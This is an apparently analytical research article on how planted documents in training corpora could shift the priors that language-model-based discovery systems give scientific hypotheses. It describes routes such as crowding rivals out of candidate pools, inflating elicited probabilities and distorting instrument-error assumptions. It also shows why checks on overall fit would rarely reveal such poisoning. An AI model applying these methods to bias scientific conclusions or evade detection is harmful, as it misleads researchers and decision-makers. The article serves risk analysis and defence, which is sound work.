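# Poisoning the Text Corpora That Give Language Models Their Priors over Scientific Hypotheses

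## How a language model comes to supply a prior over scientific hypotheses

Some AI systems compare rival scientific hypotheses by combining how well each one fits the measurements with how plausible it was before anyone made them. They get the plausibility from a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text which words tend to follow which. Outsiders can add to that text, so someone who wants a particular theory to do well could publish documents in its favour, wait for the next model to train on them, and so raise the theory's starting plausibility without altering any measurements. Researchers have studied most of these steps separately, but nobody seems to have published an experiment that tests the whole process, from planted documents to a changed verdict on a scientific question. Any estimate of the danger is therefore partly inference.

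### The probability terms

A *hypothesis* is a statement about the world that observations can count for or against. Its *prior* is its probability before the observations in question, and its *posterior* is its probability afterwards. The *data likelihood* is the probability of those observations if the hypothesis is true. Bayes' rule connects them:

$$p(h \mid D) = \frac{p(h)\,p(D \mid h)}{p(D)}$$

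Here $h$ is the hypothesis and $D$ the observations. The denominator, the *marginal likelihood*, is the probability of the observations averaged over all hypotheses, weighted by the prior.

Suppose a laboratory switches off a gene in a line of cancer cells and the cells grow slowly. Either the cells need the gene, or the reagent used to switch it off is itself toxic. Such reagents are often toxic, so suppose the prior probability is 0.2 that the cells need the gene and 0.8 that the reagent is toxic. Suppose also that growth this slow has probability 0.6 if the cells need the gene and 0.1 if the reagent is toxic. The marginal likelihood is then 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.20, and the posterior probability that the cells need the gene is 0.12 / 0.20 = 0.6.

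The same calculation is easier to follow in odds. The *prior odds* for the gene are 1 to 4. The *Bayes factor*, the ratio of the two data likelihoods, is 0.6 / 0.1 = 6. Multiplying the two gives posterior odds of 6 to 4. The measurements affect the result only through the Bayes factor, so a different prior can change the conclusion without changing the fit to the data.

The word "likelihood" causes a lot of confusion in this literature because statisticians use it for the fit between hypothesis and data, while language-model researchers use it for the probability that a model gives to a piece of text. Ellis (2023), in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, uses it both ways, describing the prior of a hypothesis as the "log likelihood" of its wording and the "likelihood" as its fit to the examples. To keep the two apart, this section calls the probability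 of a string of words its *text probability*.

### From corpus to model

Developers first train a language model to predict the text of a *corpus*, usually a huge collection of scraped web pages, along with books and papers. This stage is called *pretraining*. In *post-training*, they train the model further on smaller, more selective datasets, such as example answers to instructions or human ratings of its replies. The model learns most of its associations between words and claims in pretraining. Post-training mainly shapes how it responds to questions, though it can also change the probabilities the model states.

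Both stages are open to outsiders to some degree. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) define data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data. They point out that scraping many public sources gives attackers more opportunity to do this, and that instruction tuning and training on human feedback may also draw on large numbers of contributors. As applied to a prior, *poisoning* means changing a model's behaviour through planted documents or records. A *planted document* is a text that someone places where it may enter a corpus, in order to change the model trained on that corpus.

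A lot of work on poisoning concerns *backdoors*, planted behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a particular phrase (the trigger). But a discovery system will describe the hypothesis to the model in ordinary words, so an attacker who wants to change the model's prior needs *belief manipulation*, which requires no trigger and shifts which claims the model favours.

### Why the probability of a sentence can act as a prior

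A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a probability based on the tokens before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the text probability of the whole string.

Information theory turns that probability into a length. The best possible code for a string of probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a sentence with probability 1/1024 takes 10 bits and one a thousand times less probable takes about 20. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) gives the length in practice as the sum of $-\log_2$ of the token probabilities. Arithmetic coding comes very close to this length by narrowing an interval with each letter. Probable letters narrow it only a little, so they add few bits. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) encodes the string "AIXI" with a toy model as an example. A has probability 0.45,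 so it narrows the interval from 0–1 to 0–0.45. I has probability 0.6 after A, which narrows the interval to 0.09–0.36. After two more letters, seven binary digits are enough to identify the remaining interval.

Training reduces this quantity. Delétang and colleagues note that the standard training objective is the expected code length of the text, so pretraining amounts to searching for a code that makes the corpus short. Preferring probable sentences then means preferring sentences with short descriptions in that code. This resembles the prior in Ray Solomonoff's theoretical predictor, which Delétang and colleagues also describe. That predictor mixes all predictors that can be written as programs and gives a program of $\ell$ bits the prior weight $2^{-\ell}$, so a program 10 bits longer than its rival starts with about a thousandth of the rival's weight.

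Solomonoff's prior measures description length in a programming language fixed in advance, whereas a language model's description lengths depend on a code learned from its corpus. A claim can be short in that code because it is simple or because many people have written it down. Compression experiments by Delétang and colleagues give some idea of how much the corpus matters. Their 3.2-million-parameter transformer, trained on Wikipedia, compressed Wikipedia text to 17.0% of its original size but expanded patches of photographs to 215.8%. Much larger models do better on unfamiliar material, and Chinchilla 70B, trained mainly on text, compressed the same kind of patches to 43.4%. If familiar material is easier to compress, documents that repeatedly restate a scientific claim should shorten its encoding, whatever its merits.

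### Scoring each written hypothesis

The most literal way to get a prior from a language model is to write a hypothesis down and use the probability the model assigns to that text as the hypothesis's prior. Ellis introduced this method, and his main test case is the Number Game, in which people see a few numbers that belong to a hidden concept and judge which other numbers belong to it.

Codex, a language model for source code, takes the examples and generates up to about a hundred English descriptions, such as "powers of two". It then translates each description into Python, and running that code on the numbers 1 to 100 shows which ones qualify. The data likelihood assumes that the examples are drawn at random from the qualifying numbers, with a little noise, so it is higher for narrower concepts that still fit the examples. For the prior, a small open model, CodeGen 350M, computes the probability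 of the English description's text. Ellis's program multiplies the prior by the data likelihood for each distinct proposal and rescales the results to sum to one.

Suppose the examples are 16, 8, 2 and 64. There are seven powers of two and fifty even numbers up to 100. Ignoring the noise, each example favours "powers of two" over "even numbers" by a factor of 50/7, and four of them give a Bayes factor of about 2,600. That equals a little over 11 bits, so "even numbers" would come out ahead only if the language model used a code for it that was shorter by more than that.

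In this design, planted text could directly change the prior weight of a hypothesis. If the scoring model trains on text that makes a description eight times more probable, that description's prior odds rise eightfold against any rival whose probability is unchanged. Ellis also tried a *tuned prior*, which computes features of each description with a pretrained sentence encoder and fits the weights on those features to human judgments. The tuned prior matched the ratings of eight participants more closely than the raw text probability did. It would probably also be harder to poison, because planted text could affect only the encoder, and the human ratings would still set the weights.

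However, a few extra tokens can cancel an eleven-bit gain, even when nobody is attacking. If each extra token lowers a hypothesis's log probability by two bits, a clumsy wording with six extra tokens lowers it by 12 bits, more than the four examples raised it. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) shows the effect of wording on multiple-choice questions. Its method, ParaEval, scores several paraphrases of every answer and keeps the highest score. On a set of easy science questions, this changed some of a small model's choices from wrong to right and others from right to wrong, and the overall pattern persisted after a correction for length. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) corrects for length in another way, by comparing a sentence's text probability with the probability of drawing the same tokens at random from the vocabulary. This removes a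 fixed penalty per token but keeps the effect of word choice.

A hypothesis can be worded in many ways, but a language model assigns a separate probability to each wording. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) formally distinguishes the probabilities of token sequences, which the model supplies, from the probabilities of states of the world, which the scientist wants, and notes that someone must decide beforehand which sequences represent which state. A system that scores a single phrasing is therefore easier to attack than one that adds up many paraphrases, because repeating that one phrasing might be enough.

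### Proposing the candidates

A language model can also matter a great deal without scoring anything. *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) makes the prior inversely proportional to the number of words in a rule, so a five-word rule starts with odds of 2 to 1 over a ten-word rule regardless of the corpus.

The language model supplies candidate rules for a system that plays a version of Zendo, a game in which the player builds scenes out of coloured blocks and learns whether each scene obeys a hidden rule. The system keeps a small pool of candidates. After each experiment, GPT-4 Turbo revises the ones that fit worst, the best ones stay unchanged, and the program reweights the pool by prior and data likelihood. The best version scored 6.55 out of 8 on the test scenes, compared with 5.26 for people and 4.60 for a language model playing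 alone, so the reweighting improves performance.

Planted text could change the set of candidates here, either by adding a favoured hypothesis or by crowding out a rival. Crowding out looks more serious, because a bad candidate in the pool is still tested against the data, while a good candidate that the model never proposes gets no weight, and all the weight goes to the remaining candidates. The weighting formula in the 2024 paper divides by the probability with which the model proposed each rule. In principle, this corrects for the model proposing some rules more often than others, but it cannot give weight to a rule that was never proposed.

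This matters more when the pool is small, and the pools are small. Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues (2026) extend the same approach in *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code*, again with a prior that favours short descriptions. On 250 list-processing puzzles, their system matched human performance better with five proposals than an earlier hand-built system did with 500,000. They suggest that pretraining on human language encodes certain human priors in the proposer, which is presumably why five proposals are enough. It also means that most of the selection happens before the explicit prior is applied. On a number task, their system reproduces *anchoring*, in which a concept suggested by early examples continues to dominate later judgments. They model distracted people by cutting the pool from 70 candidates to 20. A planted hypothesis that entered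 a small pool early might be hard to displace for the same reason, though nobody has tested this.

### Sampling a prior that nobody computes

Zhang, Lian and Li (2026), in *Verbalized Particle Posterior*, go further and use the language model's output as the prior, without computing any prior probabilities. A hypothesis in their system is a passage of plain English that tells a language model how to make predictions. They start by running the model ten times on a neutral seed prompt ("You are designed to do regression") and a small batch of data, varying how random the output is. They treat the ten outputs as samples from the prior, which is only loosely accurate because the model has already seen some data.

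Each hypothesis then goes through rounds of revision. The model sees the current wording and its errors on a batch of data and proposes a new wording, and an acceptance rule decides which of the two to keep. The textbook rule, Metropolis–Hastings, accepts a new hypothesis $\theta'$ in place of $\theta$ with probability

$$\min\left(1,\; \frac{p(D \mid \theta')}{p(D \mid \theta)} \cdot \frac{p(\theta')}{p(\theta)} \cdot \frac{q(\theta \mid \theta')}{q(\theta' \mid \theta)}\right)$$

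The three ratios compare the data likelihoods, the priors and the proposal probabilities, where $q(\theta' \mid \theta)$ is the chance that the model proposes $\theta'$ when it starts from $\theta$. Zhang and colleagues keep only the ratio of data likelihoods. They drop the other two because both require computing the probability that the model writes an entire hypothesis, which they call intractable, and because their method uses the model as a black box. Ellis's use of CodeGen suggests that the obstacle is partly a lack of access, since a model that exposes its token probabilities can score a single wording with little computation. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that dropping these ratios loses the guarantee of reaching the exact posterior.

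Planted text seems able to affect the result even with the prior ratio gone. Suppose the model ignored the current hypothesis and drew every proposal from one fixed distribution $g$. A chain that accepts on data likelihood alone would then settle on $g(\theta)\,p(D \mid \theta)$, up to a constant, which is the posterior with $g$ as the prior. This holds because the traffic from $\theta$ to $\theta'$ is $g(\theta)\,g(\theta')$ times the smaller of the two data likelihoods, and the traffic back is identical. The real proposals do depend on the current hypothesis, so the match is only rough. Still, a corpus that makes the model suggest some hypothesis more often would act much like a raised prior, because the acceptance rule lacks the term that would normally correct for how often the model proposes each hypothesis. Planted text could also influence the ten starting hypotheses.

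The data can strongly limit the influence of the model that proposes hypotheses. In the classification tasks, each correct label contributes a factor of 0.95 to the data likelihood and each wrong one a factor of 0.05, so a revision that gets one fewer label right is accepted with probability 1/19, about 5%. On a task where the hidden rule is whether four digits have an even sum, switching off the acceptance rule cut accuracy from 97.2% to 75.0%. A companion version, which reweights the whole pool by data likelihood, reached 100% on that task in all three runs. A planted rule that fits the data poorly would soon be rejected on such tasks. But these are small synthetic problems with one clear answer, and all the runs used a single model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct. The proposing model has more influence in scientific disputes where several theories fit the data about equally well.

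In this design, the language model also applies each hypothesis to the data, so a poisoned corpus that changed how the model interprets a rule could distort the likelihood as well as the prior. Ellis's system and the Zendo player test hypotheses by running Python code instead, which removes most of this risk, although a language model still writes the code.

### Asking for the numbers

The most direct method is to ask the model how probable a hypothesis is. *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) presents a discovery system that does this at every step. The system repeatedly asks a model whether a written hypothesis is true and turns the count of "true" answers into a Beta distribution, a standard curve for an uncertain probability. Eight "true" answers out of ten give Beta(9, 3), with a mean of 0.75. The system then analyses real data, shows the model the results and asks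 again. If only one answer in ten is now "true", adding these answers to the first ten gives Beta(10, 12), with a mean of 0.45. The result counts as a surprise because the mean has crossed 0.5, and the search favours hypotheses near surprising ones.

Planted text could change the priors elicited from the model, and so what the system investigates next, but the direction of the effect is not obvious. If the text inflates the prior on a false claim, data that refute the claim will be surprising, which would draw the search towards that claim. If the data happen to support a planted claim, the result is unsurprising and earns no reward.

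Text supplied to a model at the time of use can also change its prior. In a follow-up, *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (2026), Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues distinguish the static prior, which training leaves in the model's parameters, from a prior that the system elicits after adding earlier findings to the prompt. Retrieving the 25 most similar findings removed about 37% of the surprises. Web pages can change a model's estimates too. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), web search made already accurate models worse and helped others modestly. Someone who controls what a system reads at the time of use may therefore not need to poison the corpus.

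Elicited probabilities are also rough even without poisoning. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability of real biological hypotheses, first with no evidence and then with experimental results added one at a time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol ranked supported hypotheses above unsupported ones fairly well, but their stated probabilities scored no better for accuracy than always answering 50%. Post-training a smaller open model on tens of thousands of such cases largely fixed its calibration, so post-training can substantially change the probabilities a model states. Igoe and colleagues also found that models tend to change their probabilities too much in response to new results. When the same model supplies both the prior and the posterior, the two need not be consistent with Bayes' rule,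 and a planted claim might distort either.

*When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (Zou and Liu, 2026), the most careful audit of elicited priors, asked models to guess regression coefficients, which measure how strongly each feature, such as a house's size, is associated with an outcome, such as its price. On New York sales from after the models' training, the elicited prior cut prediction error by 5.8% against the best conventional method when there were only 20 data points, but had no advantage by 100. When Zou and Liu replaced the feature names with "feature_1" and so on, Claude Opus 4.7 returned the same uninformative default every time, so the information came from the names and what the model associates with them. They warn that elicited priors carry the associations of the training corpus and that their audit would not detect a biased one. But on three problems whose coefficients appear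 in no corpus, such as the drop in pressure along a pipe, the model got the signs of all the relevant coefficients right. A planted claim would presumably have to compete with whatever general knowledge made that possible.

Zou and Liu's results suggest that consulting several models is a weak safeguard. Errors were nearly the same across repeated answers, paraphrased prompts and models from different companies, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 in most comparisons, and averaging 20 answers was no more accurate than taking one. Much of this overlap arose without any tampering, because the models reported each feature's effect alone when the regression needed its effect with the other features held fixed. Most of the tests also used one small model. But whatever the cause of a shared error, if a system pools $K$ answers as though they were independent, the stated variance shrinks in proportion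 to $1/K$ while the shared error stays the same. A planted claim that several developers had scraped from the same web pages would produce such an error, and consulting more of their models would increase the stated confidence in the wrong number without correcting it.

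## Theory: why a changed prior leaves the fit to observations intact

Planted text can change how plausible a theory was before anyone measured anything, but it has no bearing on how probable the measurements are if that theory is true. To see how the two stay separate, write Bayes' rule for a hypothesis $h_1$, write it again for a rival $h_2$ with the same observations $D$, and divide one equation by the other. Both have $p(D)$ as their denominator, so it cancels:

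$$\frac{p(h_1 \mid D)}{p(h_2 \mid D)} = \frac{p(D \mid h_1)}{p(D \mid h_2)} \times \frac{p(h_1)}{p(h_2)}$$

The posterior odds equal the Bayes factor times the prior odds, which is the rule the previous section applied to the cancer cells. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* points out that if everyone agrees on the data likelihoods, any disagreement about the posterior odds must come from the priors.

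A data likelihood is the probability of the observations assuming the hypothesis is true, so it doesn't depend on how plausible the hypothesis seemed beforehand. The encyclopedia's example is an HIV test that comes out positive for 99% of infected people and 5% of uninfected people, which gives a positive result a Bayes factor of 19.8. A positive result means a 69% chance of infection for a patient from a group in which 10% are infected, but only a 2% chance for one from a group in which 0.1% are infected. Someone who misled the doctor about the patient's risk group could therefore change the diagnosis, and an audit of the test would not reveal the deception.

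Checking how well each theory fits the data will therefore not reveal a poisoned prior. Checking the fit of the whole system seems more likely to reveal one, because the marginal likelihood $p(D)$ depends on the prior.

### What a contaminated prior costs in overall fit

The simplest model of a poisoned prior is a *contaminated prior*, which keeps a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the original prior and gives the remaining $\varepsilon$ to a chosen hypothesis $H$. Statisticians use this kind of mixture to study robustness. *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors* (Berger and Berliner, 1986), the standard reference, uses $\varepsilon$ to represent a statistician's doubts about their own prior. Real planted text would probably change the prior less neatly, for instance by also raising the probability of theories related to $H$, but the simple model allows an exact calculation.

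Averaging the data likelihoods with the new weights gives

$$p_\varepsilon(D) = (1-\varepsilon)\,p(D) + \varepsilon\,p(D \mid H) \;\ge\; (1-\varepsilon)\,p(D)$$

The inequality holds because the second term cannot be negative. The usual measure of overall fit is the *log loss*, $-\log_2$ of the probability that the system gave to what actually happened. It is the code length of the previous section, applied to observations where that section applied it to text. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

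$$-\log_2 p_\varepsilon(D) \;\le\; -\log_2 p(D) - \log_2(1-\varepsilon)$$

So the poisoning adds at most $-\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$ bits to the total log loss, however many observations there are. If half of the prior goes to $H$, this bound is one bit, which over a thousand observations averages to a thousandth of a bit per observation.

The extra log loss stays this small because the poisoned model is a mixture that still contains the original model, with a weight of $1-\varepsilon$. If the original model predicts better than $H$ does, Bayes' rule moves weight back to it, so the loss from the bad start does not keep accumulating. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) proves more generally that the log loss of a Bayesian mixture exceeds that of any component by at most the logarithm of one over that component's prior weight.

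The protection depends on updating. *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (2013) compares a Bayesian mixture with one that applies the same fixed weights to every observation. With fixed weights, the bound on the extra loss grows in proportion to the number of observations. A discovery system that took new weights from a poisoned language model before each prediction, and discarded what it had learned from the data, could keep adding to its losses, though someone might notice them as they accumulated.

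### A worked example with three theories

Suppose that fish keep dying in a lake in summer. The leading theory, with a prior of 0.90, is that warm water holds too little oxygen for them. A second theory, with a prior of 0.09, blames metal leaking from an old mine, and a third, with a prior of 0.01, blames a virus. Researchers record which fish died and when. The record has probability 0.02 under the oxygen theory, 0.02 under the mine theory and 0.01 under the virus theory. (All three numbers are small because the record is detailed, and any one detailed record is improbable.)

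With the original prior, the marginal likelihood is 0.018 + 0.0018 + 0.0001 = 0.0199, and the virus theory's posterior is 0.0001 / 0.0199, or 0.5%. Suppose planted text shifts half of each other theory's prior to the virus theory, so that the priors become 0.45, 0.045 and 0.505. The likelihoods don't change, so the marginal likelihood becomes 0.009 + 0.0009 + 0.00505 = 0.01495, and the virus theory's posterior rises to 0.00505 / 0.01495, or 34%. The extra log loss is $\log_2(0.0199 / 0.01495)$, or only 0.41 bits.

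Other values of $\varepsilon$ give the following results. The last column shows how many bits of evidence against the virus theory would cancel the change in its prior odds.

| Share given to the virus theory | Its posterior | Extra log loss (bits) | Maximum possible extra loss (bits) | Evidence needed to cancel the change (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 0.007 | 0.014 | 1.0 |
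| 0.1 | 5.8% | 0.07 | 0.15 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 34% | 0.41 | 1.0 | 6.7 |
| 0.9 | 82% | 0.86 | 3.3 | 9.8 |

A loss of 0.41 bits would be very hard to notice. It means the poisoned system assigned the record about three quarters of the probability that the clean one did, and a small change in how the researchers modelled measurement error could easily make as large a difference.

Gupta (2008), in *Model selection and sensitivity analysis for sequence pattern models*, uses contaminated priors to check how far conclusions about DNA patterns depend on the prior, and writes the resulting posterior as a weighted mix of two posteriors, one from each part of the prior. In the lake example, the part that came from planted text gives the virus theory a probability of 1 whatever the data are. The data can change only that part's weight, which here falls from 50% to 33%. The virus theory's posterior probability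 is that 33% plus a fraction of a percentage point from the clean part.

The damage to the fit also shrinks as the planted theory gains. If $s$ is the posterior of $H$ under the original prior and $r$ is its posterior under the contaminated one, a little algebra gives

$$\text{extra log loss} = -\log_2(1-\varepsilon) - \log_2\frac{1-s}{1-r}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, this is 1 − 0.59 = 0.41 bits. For fixed $\varepsilon$ and $s$, the loss shrinks as $r$ rises, and it gets close to its maximum only when the data have nearly refuted $H$. Someone monitoring the overall fit for poisoning would therefore see the clearest signal in cases where the poisoning had failed.

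The fit can even improve. If the planted text had favoured the mine theory, again with $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the marginal likelihood would rise slightly, from 0.0199 to 0.01995. The mine theory explains the summer record exactly as well as the oxygen theory does, so its posterior would rise from 9% to 55%. The oxygen theory would fall to 45%, compared with 60% when the planted text favours the virus. *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures and the Relationship to Prior-Data Conflict* (2015) measures this exposure by the gap between the highest and lowest posterior that any contamination of a given size can produce. For the oxygen theory with $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the range runs from 45% to 95%. The posterior is lowest when the planted text favours the best-fitting rival, so a leading theory is easiest to discredit when a rival fits the observations reasonably well.

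A much smaller $\varepsilon$ is enough if the attacker designs the planted theory to fit existing data. Suppose an experiment has produced twenty yes-or-no results and the honest theory gives each a probability of one half, so the whole record has a probability of about one in a million. The attacker then invents a theory that entails exactly those results. According to the encyclopedia, such theories are easy to make up for any body of evidence, and only a low prior can keep their posteriors low. If planted text gives this one a thousandth of the prior, its posterior is 99.9%, and the overall fit improves by ten bits. The attacker has to know the results before writing the documents. New experiments would soon expose the theory if it made any predictions about them, but a system that reanalyses published data has no new experiments to rely on.

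Small changes to the prior have the largest effect when the original model gave the data a low probability. *Consistency of Bayes Estimates* works out the derivative of a Bayesian estimate with respect to the prior, and the marginal likelihood appears in its denominator. For the posterior of $H$, the slope at $\varepsilon = 0$ is $(1-s)\,p(D \mid H)/p(D)$. The slope is 0.5 for the virus theory, so a 1% share of the prior adds half a percentage point to its posterior. For the theory built around twenty results, the slope is about a million if that theory had almost no weight to begin with.

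### How observations can undo the change

Contamination multiplies the prior odds of $H$ by

$$1 + \frac{\varepsilon}{(1-\varepsilon)\,p(H)}$$

For the virus theory, with $p(H) = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the factor is 101, or 6.7 bits. Cancelling the change takes seven new observations if each favours the theory's rivals by a full bit, about 67 if each favours them by 0.1 bit, and more than 660 at a hundredth of a bit. Because the number of bits depends on the logarithm of $p(H)$, a theory that started out far less plausible needs only somewhat more evidence to cancel the change. With a prior of one in a million and the same $\varepsilon$, it takes 20 bits, or 200 observations at 0.1 bit each.

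One toss of a fair coin provides, on average, about a tenth of a bit of evidence against the claim that the coin lands heads 68% of the time. Individual tosses vary a lot, and the total over 67 tosses would typically differ from 6.7 bits by four or five bits in either direction, so a careful researcher would want more evidence. Still, this is a modest amount by laboratory standards. In the encyclopedia's coin example, 100 tosses give 72 heads, which favours a 75% coin over a fair one by about 14 bits. Even with a prior of 100 to 1 in favour of the fair coin, almost exactly the size of the change to the virus theory, its posterior odds are only about 0.006 to 1.

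The poisoned system's odds, however, always stay 101 times as high as the clean system's, because both systems multiply their odds by the same Bayes factors. After 67 further observations, the poisoned system gives the virus theory a probability of about 0.5% and the clean one gives it 0.005%. When statisticians say that the data have "washed out" the prior, they mean that the difference between the probabilities, which is what counts for most decisions, has become too small to matter.

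Several theorems give conditions under which this must happen. Vovk (2007), in *Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability*, traces the idea to at least Bruno de Finetti in 1937 and credits the first general mathematical result to David Blackwell and Lester Dubins in 1962. In the version in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), two people hold different priors over the same hypotheses and see the same observations. If their priors are *absolutely continuous* with respect to each other, meaning that they assign probability zero to the same events, then their forecasts of all future observations grow arbitrarily close, and each person can be certain of this in advance. A contaminated prior meets the condition as long as $\varepsilon$ is less than one and the original prior gave $H$ some weight.

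*Merging and testing opinions* (2014) shows that the condition is nearly necessary as well as sufficient. It can fail even without tampering, and according to *Bayes and empirical Bayes* (2012) it often does in *nonparametric* problems, where the hypotheses are too varied for a fixed list of parameters to describe. Persi Diaconis and David Freedman showed that in such problems two Bayesians come to agree, in a somewhat weaker sense, if and only if the posterior of one of them converges to the truth, whatever the truth is.

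Hypotheses written in English are arguably an easier case, because there are only countably many sentences and a language model normally gives each one a nonzero probability. A system that scored every possible sentence would therefore satisfy the condition, whether or not it was poisoned. But no system does that, and in a pool of ten or a hundred candidates, everything outside the pool has probability zero.

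*Bayesian Statistical Inference for Psychological Research* (Edwards, Lindman and Savage, 1963) introduced a different argument, the principle of *stable estimation*, which applies to finite amounts of data. It explains why scientists can often ignore the exact shape of their priors. Suppose the data strongly favour some region of values for an unknown quantity. If the prior is fairly flat within that region and not enormously higher elsewhere, the posterior will be nearly the same as if the prior had been flat everywhere.

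A contaminated prior is about the worst case for this principle, because it puts a spike of probability on a single hypothesis. If a coin with an unknown rate of heads gives 60 heads in 100 tosses, a flat prior leads to a posterior probability of about 2% that the rate lies between 0.49 and 0.51, and other smooth priors give similar answers. But if half of the prior goes to the claim that the rate is exactly 0.5 and the other half stays flat, that claim ends up with a posterior of 52%. This is because 60 heads is slightly more probable at a rate of exactly 0.5 than under the flat prior, which spreads its probability over every possible rate. Edwards and colleagues pointed out that data can strongly support such a precise hypothesis by Bayesian standards while a classical test rejects it. The usual reassurance that reasonable priors all lead to the same conclusion therefore does not cover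 a prior with a spike in it, although more tosses would eventually settle the matter.

### When observations leave the change in place

The merging theorems describe the long run, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* notes the standard complaint that the long run may be too long. The encyclopedia's entry on inductive logic gives a more practical result. After $n$ observations, the ratio of a false hypothesis's data likelihood to the true one's will be below any chosen small number with probability at least $1 - \psi/n$. $\psi$ can be calculated and depends on how much the two hypotheses differ in their predictions for the experiments. If they predict almost the same results, a great many observations may be needed.

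Many scientific questions that people would want an AI system to help with are of this kind. A rare disease may have thirty patients in the literature, and a field study may last one season. At 0.1 bit each, thirty observations supply three bits of evidence, which would cut the virus theory's probability from 34% to about 6%. That is still twelve times the 0.5% it had without the poisoning or the new data.

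Collecting more data of the same kind does not help distinguish two theories that make the same predictions about them. The oxygen theory and the mine theory give the summer record the same probability, so their Bayes factor is 1 and their posterior odds equal their prior odds. If they agree about every summer, this will still be true after a century of summers. Suppose they disagree about winter, when cold water holds plenty of oxygen but the mine still leaks. The oxygen theory gives winter deaths a probability of 0.01, and the mine theory gives them 0.5. With the original prior, the system puts the chance of winter deaths at about 5%. After planted text has moved half of the prior to the mine theory, that chance rises to 28%, yet the poisoned system fits every past observation at least as well as the clean one.

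The one-bit limit on log loss will also apply to winter observations once some have been made. But it limits the total over many forecasts, so it offers little assurance to a lake manager who spends a year's budget based on a single forecast. People also most need a theory for forecasts beyond the tested range, since within that range they could look at what happened before.

A campaign could also go on for years, with fresh text planted for every new model. The encyclopedia's convergence result uses only data likelihoods, so it still holds when people revise their priors, and the posteriors still converge unless the revisions push the prior of the true hypothesis towards zero too quickly. If each new model multiplied the odds against the truth by another factor of 101, offsetting that would take at least 67 observations per model at 0.1 bit each. Whether planted text could compound like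 this is an empirical question, but a constant amount of it probably would not.

### When poisoning reaches the data likelihood

The argument so far holds only if something outside the language model computes the data likelihoods. It fails for designs like the Verbalized Particle Posterior, where the language model also applies each hypothesis to the data. Under the scoring that Zhang and colleagues use for classification, a hypothesis loses 4.2 bits for each label that the model gets wrong instead of right. If poisoning made the model misapply a rival theory to just two data points, the rival would lose 8.5 bits, which is more than the 101-fold change in the virus theory's prior odds.

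This kind of damage also has no overall limit. A bad prior enters the calculation once and the data then count against it, but a misread theory loses support with every observation to which the model misapplies it, so collecting more data can make the conclusion worse. According to the encyclopedia, a science whose members disagreed widely about data likelihoods would lose its empirical objectivity, and people who disagreed in that way would arguably be discussing different theories under the same name, as a poisoned model and its users might be. But this damage is easier to find than a bad prior, because a person or a short program can recompute the predictions and compare them with the model's.

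Planted text could also change the data likelihood, less obviously, through claims about instruments and methods. Most theories predict a measurement only together with background assumptions, such as how large an instrument's errors tend to be, and the encyclopedia treats every data likelihood as conditional on these assumptions. Suppose a measurement lands exactly where one theory predicted and three standard errors from its rival's prediction. With normally distributed errors, the Bayes factor is about 90. If planted documents led the model to double its estimate of the instrument's errors, the distance would shrink to one and a half standard errors and the Bayes factor to about 3. These documents would not need to mention either theory, so a search for text that promotes the favoured theory would miss them.

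Theories with adjustable numbers open a third route. The data likelihood of such a theory is an average over the possible values of the number, weighted by how plausible each value is, so it is not fixed until someone specifies those weights. Suppose a theory allows a coin to land heads either 60% or 90% of the time, and ten tosses give six heads. The theory's data likelihood is more than six times as high if the 60% version has nine tenths of the weight as it is if the 90% version does. Gupta tests sensitivity to the prior partly for this reason, since a Bayes factor between two such models always depends on the priors inside them. Regression coefficients that *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures and the Relationship to Prior-Data Conflict* would class as secondary are a typical case. Its method examines sensitivity to the prior on the quantity of interest separately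 from sensitivity to the prior on everything else. When a language model supplies the prior on such coefficients, as in the experiments by Zou and Liu, it already influences how well each theory fits the data.

So the prior and the fit are strictly separate only when the hypothesis fully specifies its predictions, the background assumptions come from a trustworthy source, and the language model does not perform the calculation. Ellis's number concepts come close to meeting these conditions, but a theory of why fish die in a lake usually doesn't.

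### When nobody proposes the right theory

A contaminated prior still gives every original hypothesis some weight, and both the limit on log loss and the recovery under new data depend on this. If the language model never proposes a theory, that theory has zero weight, and data cannot increase it.

Suppose this happens to the oxygen theory for the lake. The system rescales the other two priors to 0.9 for the mine and 0.1 for the virus, and after updating on the summer record it gives the mine theory 95% and the virus theory 5%. The extra log loss is 0.07 bits, even less than in the original example, because the mine theory accounts for the summer data just as well. The odds between the mine and the virus are unchanged at 18 to 1, so comparing the two theories doesn't reveal the system's error, which is to treat them as the only possibilities.

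If the oxygen theory is true and the fish survive the winter, a system that still has the theory on its list will soon return to it, however low its prior. A system without it can only choose the best of the remaining theories, and its extra log loss grows with every observation that the missing theory would have predicted better. This growing loss is a sign that a theory is missing, since a contaminated prior alone would not produce it. But a researcher who looks only at the posteriors may see one theory at 99% and consider the question settled.

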